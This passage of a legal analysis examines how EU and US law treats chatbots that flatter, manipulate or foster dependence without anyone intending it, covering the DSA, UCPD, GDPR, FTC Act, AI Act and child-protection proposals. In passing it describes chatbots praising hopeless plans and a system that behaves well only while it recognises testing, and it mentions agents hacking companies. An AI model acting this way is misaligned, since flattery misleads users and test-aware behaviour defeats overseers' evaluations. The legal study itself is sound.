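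| Law | Finding of breach | Order to stop | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, very large platforms | No fault needed | No fault needed | Fines only for intent or negligence, up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
| UCPD | No fault needed for misleading practices; lack of diligence under the general clause | No proof of intent or negligence needed | Depends on national law; intent can affect the amount |
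| GDPR | No intent needed, but some duties depend on reasonable precautions | No fault needed | Fines only for intent or negligence, up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Section 5 | No intent needed | No intent needed | Refunds only for conduct a reasonable person would have known was dishonest or fraudulent; penalties only after an earlier order or with knowledge |
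| California's Unfair Competition Law | No fault needed | No fault needed | Refunds and penalties without proof of fault; willfulness affects the size of the penalty |

### Orders and fines in the EU

Under Article 73 of the DSA, the Commission can find that a very large platform broke the rules and order it to stop, whatever the company intended. But Article 74, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*, allows fines only if the provider acted "intentionally or negligently", even if it broke a commitment that the Commission made binding. A provider that ignores an order also faces periodic payments of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

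The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), which fined X over its blue checkmarks, shows that this requires little evidence of what anyone was thinking. The Commission concluded that X "could not have been unaware" that it was breaking the law. Before the launch, employees had written a long document warning that the new checkmark could confuse users, and X acknowledged in its own risk report that some people might misread it. Yet X told the Commission that it had done no research or A/B testing on how users understood the checkmark. The Commission cited this evidence both in finding the breach and in setting the fine, so knowledge can strengthen a case even where the prohibition does not require it.

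The Commission ordered X to end the breach and not to repeat conduct with "the same or an equivalent object or effect". It reduced the fines because the law was new and this was the first decision under it, so later companies cannot count on the same discount. A court may still overturn the decision. heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations* reports three court actions filed on 16 February 2026. According to EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026), X.AI Holdings asks the court in one of them to annul the whole decision or at least the fines.

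The Commission addressed the decision to three companies and to Elon Musk personally. Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, explains that the Commission borrowed the idea of a "single economic unit" from competition law. If the courts accept this, a chatbot's owners could not escape a DSA fine by running the chatbot through a subsidiary with little money.

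Consumer authorities can act even earlier. Article 11 of the European Union's *Directive 2005/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005), the UCPD, requires member states to let courts or authorities prohibit an imminent unfair practice without proof of loss, intention or negligence. In principle, an authority with test results for an unreleased version could stop the launch.

Article 13 of the UCPD as amended (European Union (2022)) lists factors for setting penalties, such as the scale and duration of the breach, the trader's efforts to repair the harm, earlier breaches and the profit from the breach. Intent is not on the list, but the list is open-ended. In coordinated cross-border cases, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the trader's turnover in the countries concerned. The DFA would keep that requirement and let the Commission fine companies up to 6% of worldwide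 turnover, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog.

Since 2022 the UCPD has also entitled consumers to remedies such as compensation or a price reduction, but member states set the conditions. Germany requires intent or negligence for damages, though not for an injunction like the one against the clinic in Hamm. A German court might therefore stop the flattery without awarding the woman with the DVD rental shop a refund of her subscription fees. Article 54 of the DSA also refers to compensation under EU and national law, but Peers (2026) notes that the courts have not yet clarified whether individuals can enforce the DSA themselves.

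Data protection authorities can likewise order changes without proving fault. But they can impose fines only for intentional or negligent breaches of the GDPR. The Court of Justice interpreted Article 83 this way in *Deutsche Wohnen* (C-807/21, 2023), where Berlin's data protection authority had fined a property company more than €14 million for keeping tenants' data in an archive that offered no way to delete it. The authority does not have to identify a guilty employee or show that managers knew. It is enough that the company could not have been unaware that its conduct was an infringement, whether or not it realized that it was breaking the GDPR.

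The provider therefore cannot avoid a fine just because no employee wrote the intrusive question about medicines. It can still argue that it took reasonable precautions and had no way of knowing that the chatbot asked such things.

### Orders, refunds and penalties in the United States

Section 13(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency ask a federal court to stop a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. The FTC need not prove intent, but an appeals court held in *FTC v. Shire ViroPharma* (2019) that a past violation is not enough. If a provider withdraws an update that makes its chatbot flatter users within days, as OpenAI did, a court may have nothing left to stop. The FTC could still bring a case in its own administrative proceedings.

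For decades, courts also ordered refunds under Section 13(b). The FTC said it had returned $11.2 billion to nearly 10 million consumers this way in five years. The Supreme Court unanimously ended the practice in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), holding that Section 13(b) authorizes injunctions but not refunds. The lower court had ordered the lender to pay $1.27 billion over misleading payday loans, and the justices did not dispute the deception.

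The FTC can still seek refunds under Section 19, but the process is slower. If a company has broken only the general ban in Section 5, the FTC must first obtain a final order in its own proceedings. It must then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was "dishonest or fraudulent". The agency does not have to show what any executive actually knew, but the standard is still hard to apply to unintended flattery. A provider that trains its chatbot to earn thumbs-up ratings and fails to notice that it flatters users may be careless without being dishonest. The FTC would have a stronger case if the provider saw in its own tests that the chatbot sold subscriptions by praising hopeless plans, and said nothing.

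The FTC cannot impose a civil penalty for a first violation of Section 5's general ban. It can seek more than $50,000 per violation from a company that breaks an order against it. It can also seek penalties from a company that knowingly breaks a specific rule, or that continues a practice it actually knows is unlawful after the FTC has condemned that practice in a contested case against someone else. Amazon's settlement could include a large penalty because the FTC also relied on ROSCA, which Congress made enforceable in the same way as a specific FTC rule. No comparable rule covers flattery, and Sayyed points out that the FTC's proposed policy on AI accuracy cannot bind companies as a formal rule would.

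Penalties for breaking an order can add up quickly. Reader's Digest had agreed not to use imitation checks in its promotions, then mailed similar material. In 1981 an appeals court treated each of about 17.9 million mailings as a separate violation and upheld a $1.75 million penalty, or roughly ten cents per mailing. If courts counted chatbot replies the same way, the number of violations would hardly limit the penalty, so its size would depend on factors such as good faith and harm.

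### What a first order would change

These rules suggest that a lack of intent protects a provider's money only for a while:

1. A first case over unintended replies will probably end in an order to change the chatbot rather than a large payment.
2. The order, or published test results, will tell the provider about the tendency.
3. If similar replies continue, the provider can no longer call them innocent.

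Practice so far partly supports the prediction that an order will come first. The DeepSeek case ended in binding commitments and the Hamm case in an injunction, and a very large platform can avoid a DSA fine by offering commitments before the final decision. In the US, the rules on refunds and penalties make an order the most likely outcome for the FTC. In the EU, however, the first decision against X included a fine, and negligence would be enough for a fine over chatbot flattery. Large providers have been publicly warned about the risk of flattery since April 2025.

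The order would also have to be specific. In *LabMD*, the appeals court threw out the FTC's order because it required the laboratory to run a reasonable data security program without specifying what that meant. An order not to flatter users would have the same defect. An order could instead require that the chatbot endorse no more than 5% of the hopeless plans in an agreed test, but the size of the test would matter. A chatbot with a true rate of 4% complies, yet by chance it would fail about 18% of tests with 200 plans, compared with only about 1% of tests with 2,000.

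How much the provider learns depends on the source. An order against it establishes that its chatbot flatters people and that an authority considers this illegal. A benchmark of its current model shows only the flattery. Results for a rival's model, or for a version since replaced, show only that chatbots can flatter people, which counts as awareness of a risk on the scale from purpose to no fault. Other companies can still learn from a decision against one provider. MLex's *X's EU digital services law fine decision published* (2026) reports that the Commission published the reasoning behind its decision against X in May 2026. Providers of online platforms can now read what the Commission expects.

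In the EU, under *Deutsche Wohnen*, a company can be negligent without realizing that its conduct is illegal. In the US, the FTC can seek a penalty based on someone else's case only if the company actually knew that the practice was unlawful and the earlier case ended in a contested order. A settlement with one chatbot provider would therefore not expose its rivals to such penalties, even if the press reported it widely.

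The weakest part of the argument is the step from knowing about the replies to being at fault for them. Suppose an order leads a provider to retrain its chatbot, and the share of hopeless plans it praises falls from 75% to 4%. The provider knows some flattery will continue, but if nobody knows how to remove it without making the chatbot wrongly discourage people, the provider is hardly at fault, unlike one that changed nothing. "Similar replies" is also vague. A provider can infer little from an order about business plans about whether its chatbot congratulates people who stop taking their medication, although the order gives it good reason to check.

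A provider therefore loses the defense that it lacked intent once it ignores a warning, but a careful provider may have a lasting defense against fines that require fault. An FTC order is stricter, because a company that breaches it can owe penalties even if it tried to comply. This is another reason to write orders that a provider can meet.

### Negligence and unpredictable models

Negligence does not usually depend on predicting the exact event, so a provider could be negligent about a reply it could not predict. A bus company has to check its brakes even though it does not know which bus will have an accident. A chatbot provider can similarly estimate how often its model flatters people without predicting any particular compliment.

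In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose and sank, Judge Learned Hand expressed the duty of care as a comparison. A precaution is required if its burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* multiplied by the size of the loss *L*:

B < P × L

Suppose 2% of a provider's updates are seriously sycophantic, and each of these costs users $5 million before the provider withdraws it. The expected harm is $100,000 per update. A test that costs $20,000 and catches half of the bad updates prevents $50,000 of harm on average, so skipping it is negligent. For a chatbot with a hundredth of the users, the same test would prevent only $500 of harm, and the provider could reasonably use a cheaper one. Hand's formula does not bind EU authorities, but the European Commission likewise told X that a wider reach calls for greater diligence.

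The first provider whose chatbot flatters users in a way that no reasonable test reveals may be blameless. Once researchers publish a practical way to detect that flattery, a careful provider should use it, so failing to catch the flattery can then be negligent.

A provider's promises also matter. X argued that any verification system makes mistakes. The Commission answered that fewer fake accounts would not end the deception, because X had promised that accounts were authentic by calling them "verified". A provider that advertises advice "free of flattery" would have the same problem if 4% of its replies were flattering. A provider that publishes its error rate could more easily defend the remaining errors.

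### Whether liability discourages testing

If knowing about a problem makes a company liable, its lawyers may advise it not to look for one. X argued similarly that providers would put less detail into their risk reports if the Commission used those reports against them. The Commission replied that ignoring the reports would encourage companies to treat risk assessment as "a mere formality". This is a good reason to use the reports, but it does not fully answer X, because a company can complete every required assessment and still choose bland wording or tests it expects to pass.

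Companies have less to gain from ignorance where failing to test is itself a breach. Ignorance can be expensive under the DSA's duties to assess and mitigate risk, as the AliExpress fine shows. Stan (2026), in *AliExpress fine*, calls it the largest DSA penalty up to that point. The GDPR's duty of data protection by design also discourages ignorance. Companies gain less from ignorance, too, when outsiders can run the tests. Fabbri observes that researchers without confidential information could in principle have reproduced most of the evidence against X. Many tests for flattery also require no confidential information.

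Authorities can reduce the incentive to stay ignorant by treating a company that finds and fixes a problem much better than one that never looked. Under Article 13 of the UCPD, authorities already count a trader's efforts to repair harm in its favor, and under Article 83 of the GDPR they consider whether the company reported the breach itself. The incentive to stay ignorant is stronger in the United States because Section 5 imposes no general duty to test chatbots for flattery. An FTC order can require one company to test, but it doesn't bind that company's competitors.

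## Bans written for AI systems and chatbot behaviour

Most of the laws discussed so far regulate traders, platforms or the use of data, so lawyers have to fit a chatbot's replies into categories meant for something else. A few newer rules cover AI systems directly. The EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative systems, the proposed KIDS Act would regulate how chatbots behave toward minors, and several US states have laws on companion chatbots. In principle, these rules suit unintended replies better, but the AI Act's ban requires serious harm, and most of the others focus on children or on crises such as suicide.

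### "Purposefully" and "effect" in the AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act applies to a system that uses subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The techniques must have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behavior by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The UCPD has a similar test. The distortion must also cause significant harm to someone, or be reasonably likely to.

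"Purposefully" suggests an intent test, while "effect" suggests an effect test. A provider could reconcile them by arguing that someone must have chosen the technique on purpose but need not have wanted the result. Under that reading, a company that deliberately makes its chatbot plead with users who want to leave could break the law even if it never meant them to lose sleep, but a company that unintentionally trained its chatbot to flatter users could not.

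The drafting history gives this reading some support. The Future of Privacy Forum recounts that the European Commission's first proposal covered only subliminal techniques, and only in systems intended to change behavior. The final text added manipulative and deceptive techniques and the word "effect". Lawmakers no longer required intent to change behavior, but they put "purposefully" before the new techniques.

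The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* interpret the ban more broadly, to cover systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so" as well. A system may learn to manipulate from training text that contains a lot of manipulation, or because people rate manipulative replies highly. The second route resembles how chatbots learn to flatter. The guidelines cite the paper by Carroll and colleagues, which also defines manipulation without requiring human intent.

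This interpretation has a basis in the Act, which defines AI systems as having explicit or implicit objectives. If a system can have an objective that nobody programmed, "purposefully" can refer to what the system is geared toward rather than what the provider intended. The Commission also reads "purposefully" as not applying to deceptive techniques, so false or misleading information is enough if it deceives people. That reading helps a case about a biased reply, although grammatically "purposefully" could modify both "manipulative" and "deceptive".

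The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) acknowledges that the guidelines do not bind courts and that the Court of Justice's interpretation is final. Breaches of Article 5 carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and the Commission concludes that the bans should be interpreted narrowly. A provider would therefore argue that "purposefully" keeps its ordinary meaning. The Commission's reading still seems better, because the Act works like product safety law, and a system that manipulates people because this scored well in training is as dangerous as one built to do it. But a court could reasonably disagree.

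### Precautions and incidental manipulation

The guidelines exclude "merely incidental" manipulative behavior from the ban, as long as the provider has taken appropriate precautions where significant harm is reasonably likely. This interpretation is odd because precautions do not make a system's behavior any less purposeful. In practice, it makes the ban resemble a negligence rule. If a chatbot praises 75% of hopeless business plans, the behavior is hardly incidental, but a provider that has reduced the rate to 4% could invoke the exception.

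The Commission handles hallucinations similarly. A chatbot that incidentally produces false information may fall outside the ban, especially if the provider has warned users and built in safeguards. But this applies only if the system is neither meant for nor used in sensitive areas such as health. The provider of a general-purpose chatbot that many people ask about their medicines would struggle to meet that condition.

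The guidelines contain several examples involving chatbots and similar systems:

| The Commission's example | Does the ban apply? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| A well-being chatbot leads users to exercise to excess without rest or water, against its provider's intentions | Yes | Serious harm was foreseeable and the provider took no suitable precautions |
| A companion app makes users emotionally dependent | Yes, if significant harm is likely | The risk of suicide or of harm to others |
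| A companion app's human-like manner makes users more engaged | No | It creates no unhealthy attachment or other serious harm |
| A therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help users stop smoking | No | The discomfort is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it |
| A system behaves well only while it recognizes that someone is testing it | Possibly | Serious harm must be reasonably likely |

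The well-being chatbot is the example closest to an unintended reply, because the provider wanted the opposite of what happened. The Commission considers it enough that the chatbot can seriously distort some users' behavior and that the provider did not take appropriate measures. If courts agree, a provider cannot defend itself by showing that it instructed the chatbot, in the system prompt, to promote health.

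### The threshold of significant harm

Most unintended replies will not meet the requirement of significant harm. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and the Commission weighs its severity, scale, duration and reversibility, and how vulnerable the victims are. The effect on each individual must still be material. If flattery leads thousands of people to buy a $20 subscription, their small losses probably do not add up to significant harm, unlike the overcharges to Orkin's customers under Section 5. A reply that leads a user to lose their savings or stop necessary medication could meet the requirement.

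It is less clear when emotional dependence is serious enough for the ban to apply. BEUC's *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026) recommends that the AI Act clearly recognize psychological damage from dependency and emotional manipulation, without requiring physical harm. The Commission's guidelines already treat psychological harm as a separate type of harm, so an amendment would mainly make the Commission's opinion binding. But the guidelines' example of a companion app mentions suicidal behavior, so it is unclear whether milder harm counts.

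Recital 29 protects "common and legitimate commercial practices", such as advertising, from being treated as manipulative in themselves, but it does not exempt all advertising. A biased reply that breaches the UCPD is hard to call legitimate. Such a reply would rarely cause significant harm, though, since the man who asked for the best assistant has at worst paid for an inferior one.

Mooij and Puri describe an advertisement that could do more damage. A user distressed by a breakup asks a chatbot for advice, and it recommends spending money on self-care, with links to clothes and shoes. They find it hard to say when such a user is legally vulnerable, because the same person may also use the chatbot to look up recipes. They suggest, among other ideas, classifying the prompt instead of the person, so that a question about a breakup would bring more protection than one about apple pie. The Commission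 would let authorities examine the effect on a specific person, rather than the "average" individual, when manipulation is highly personalized. This test suits chatbots better than the UCPD's average-consumer test, though an authority could need access to private conversations to apply it.

### Enforcement and the newest ban

The Act's provisions on fines have applied since August 2025, but its enforcement rules for the bans took effect only on 2 August 2026. According to a 2026 review report published by the Council of the European Union, member states were still choosing the responsible authorities. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has also been able to demand documents, obtain access to general-purpose models for evaluation and require corrective measures (WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026)). Such access would help in a case about flattery because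 investigators could test the model directly.

As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have applied Article 5(1)(a) to a flattering chatbot. The AI Office's best-known inquiry, into OpenAI and Anthropic, concerns AI agents that hacked other companies, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents (Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*).

Lawmakers amended Article 5 in July 2026 but did not change its wording on manipulation. The amendment bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate material, and it has applied since 2 December 2026. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026), it covers systems made for this purpose, and also systems for which such output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" if the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safety measures.

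This formula would work well for flattery. "Reproducible" excludes a reply that the sampling produced only once, "foreseeable" removes the need to find a purpose, and a provider with good safeguards has a defense. But a provider accused of manipulation could cite the formula to argue that lawmakers know how to cover unintended output and chose not to do so in Article 5(1)(a). An authority could answer that the Commission had published its broad reading more than a year earlier and that lawmakers did not correct it. Neither argument is conclusive, because lawmakers' silence in an amendment about sexual images is weak evidence of what they thought about flattery.

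### The proposed KIDS Act

On 17 September 2026, the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would cover social media, games, app stores and chatbots. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) points out that the Act and the DFA would be the first EU legislation to use the term "addictive design" in operative provisions. Article 14 would require providers of AI companions, and of general conversational chatbots that minors can use, to avoid design features and system behaviors that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies".

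At the launch, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that chatbots could no longer play the role of "human friends" to minors (Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*). The text Roeingh describes is narrower because it prohibits only simulated relationships that are likely to make a minor dependent, not emotional engagement itself.

Article 14 covers "system behaviors", which can include unintended replies because a behavior is what the system does, whether or not someone planned it. This largely defeats the argument providers can make under Article 25 of the DSA, that a chatbot's words are not part of its interface and that nobody designed them. The phrase "likely to" also means that the test depends on the behavior's effect, with no need to prove a purpose.

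The wording also fits harm that no single reply causes. Roeingh imagines a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed them and promises always to be there. Each message sounds kind, but over several months the child may come to rely on the chatbot at the expense of relationships with other people. It is hard to say when this has gone too far. A lonely teenager may benefit from some comfort, and the same chatbot may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. Providers would have to assess the risk before release, but dependence that develops over months is hard to detect in testing. All but small providers would also have to monitor the risk afterwards.

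Roeingh criticizes Article 14 for not expressly mentioning training, although training can produce the constant agreement and empathy that make a chatbot feel like a friend. The omission matters less for a company that trains its own model, because it has to change whatever causes unlawful behavior, including the training. The criticism is stronger for a provider that rents another company's model and cannot retrain it. An explicit duty on the developer would help that provider comply.

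Article 14 would also bar chatbots by default from using information from a minor's earlier conversations in later ones, except where safety requires it. This may reduce flattery as a side effect, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that models agreed inappropriately more often when a profile of the user preceded the question. It would not reduce flattery within one long conversation. The safety exception is necessary, because a chatbot should not forget that a child talked about suicide the night before, but the provider may then have to keep some of the most sensitive things a child has said.

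The proposal sets no minimum age for chatbots, although it would generally bar children under 13 from having accounts on certain social media and video services. Younger children could use chatbots through parental controls. In *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*, Galissaire (2026) doubts that parents know enough for this to work. In a survey of 970 French children and teenagers, 40% of those aged 11 and 12 said they used general-purpose AI at least weekly, while parents put the figure at 26%. Of the 11- and 12-year-olds who used generative AI, 14% confided in it. Parents who don't know that a child confides in a chatbot are unlikely to notice that it flatters the child, which is a good reason to place the main duty on the provider.

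### State laws on companion chatbots

American states have acted sooner but required less. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is a machine if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a protocol to prevent it from producing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. Operators that know a user is a minor must also remind the user to take a break at least every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images.

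New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to remind users regularly that the companion is not human and to make reasonable efforts to detect and respond to signs of suicidal thoughts. Neither New York nor California requires proof that a company intended harm. But the extra duties toward minors in California's SB 243 depend on what the operator knows about a user's age, so a company that avoids finding out may escape them. Article 14 of the KIDS Act would apply to any covered chatbot accessible to minors, which would remove that advantage.

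The two states differ more on who may sue. In California, a person injured by a violation can claim actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Mills notes that victims therefore need not wait for a regulator. In New York, only the Attorney General can enforce the law. Mills also names Connecticut's SB 5 among the laws that restrict companion services more tightly.

Neither California's nor New York's law prohibits flattery. An earlier draft of California's SB 243 would have required reasonable steps against rewards and other features that encourage heavier use, but the legislature dropped that clause. A chatbot can therefore praise every plan users share if it regularly reminds them that it is a machine, and these reminders do little to make users doubt the praise.

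Federal bills come closer to addressing manipulative replies that nobody designed. The Youth AI Privacy Act, a 2026 bill in the US Congress, includes a finding that advertising in chatbots "may subtly steer users toward certain products based on how the model was trained". That description includes biased replies that nobody ordered. Whitford (2026) reports on a House proposal from July that would make developers switch off harmful design features for minors and regularly assess whether their chatbots foster emotional dependence. The assessment duty would partly make up for the lack of a general testing duty under Section 5. Bills like these have no legal force unless Congress passes them.

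### The same flattery at 40 and at 15

Suppose the woman with the DVD rental shop is 40, and tests show that her chatbot praises most hopeless plans. On the Commission's reading of the AI Act, it does not matter that nobody intended this. Losing her savings could be significant harm, but the authority would still have to show that the praise was likely to change her decision. If she lost only her subscription fees, the ban would not apply. The KIDS Act protects minors, so it would help her only if a provider that cannot tell its users' ages makes the chatbot less flattering for everyone.

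If the user is 15 and wants to spend €400 from a summer job on old DVDs to rent out to classmates, Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act may be relevant. It bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or their social or economic situation. It does not include the word "purposefully", and an authority need not show that the system impaired an informed decision. But the provider could argue that a chatbot that flatters everyone does not exploit anyone's age. The guidelines offer some support for this argument, since they state that a system with an accidental bias against poor people does not automatically exploit their poverty, unless the provider knows that significant harm is likely and fails to act. Losing €400 would be painful for a 15-year-old but would hardly count as significant harm.

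Article 14 of the KIDS Act would not cover this reply either, because praising a business plan does not simulate a personal relationship. It could apply if the chatbot also told the boy for weeks that it was proud of him, took his side in every quarrel with his friends and said it missed him. An authority would then have to show that this behavior was likely to make him emotionally dependent, but not that he had suffered serious harm or that anyone had planned the behavior. The Act therefore largely leaves out flattery that is bad advice but does not create attachment.

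### Whether chatbots need their own rules

Supporters of specific rules point to gaps in the older laws. In a May briefing for the European Parliament's research service, Negreiro and Anaç (2026) note that the EU has no legal framework specifically for AI companions, although the AI Act, the DSA and the GDPR may apply to them. In its *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, welcomes Article 14 because it says existing EU law "does not adequately address" the risks to children, including emotional dependence and harmful replies in a crisis. The institute also wants someone independent to verify that the protections work.

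This argument is convincing when the harm has little to do with buying anything. Consumer law fits poorly when a chatbot turns a boy against his friends, and the AI Act applies only when the likely harm is significant. Specific rules can also require companies to test a chatbot before release, whereas a ban on unfair practices mostly leads to cases after people have complained.

The opposing worry is that a special law makes the general one look inapplicable. A provider could argue that if the EU needs a new act to stop chatbots from making minors dependent, making adults dependent must be legal. EPIC and Dickinson, who both consider general-purpose law ready for AI, would reject that conclusion, and the legislation gives them good reason to. Article 2(9) of the AI Act leaves consumer protection law in force, and the European Commission adds that companies may not use the Act's bans, or the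 exceptions to them, to justify breaking other laws. The Commission also describes the dark patterns in Article 25 of the DSA as examples of the AI Act's manipulative or deceptive techniques when they are likely to cause significant harm. SB 243's duties likewise apply in addition to those under other laws. The court in Hamm held a clinic responsible for its chatbot's false answers without needing a special law.

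The worry is more realistic as a prediction about priorities than as a legal argument. Authorities with few staff may concentrate on new duties that are easy to check, such as a reminder every three hours, and ignore flattery of adults. Lawmakers may also consider the problem solved once they have protected children. Technical standards could counteract this, because they need not treat users differently by age or separate companions from ordinary assistants. Tech Policy Press' *Intimate Functionality* describes standard 7014.1, from 2026, which treats simulated care as a design property of every assistant tuned to sound warm. Its 29 recommendations also cover sycophancy. Such a standard is voluntary, but a court could use it as evidence when deciding what care consumers can expect from a chatbot provider under the UCPD.
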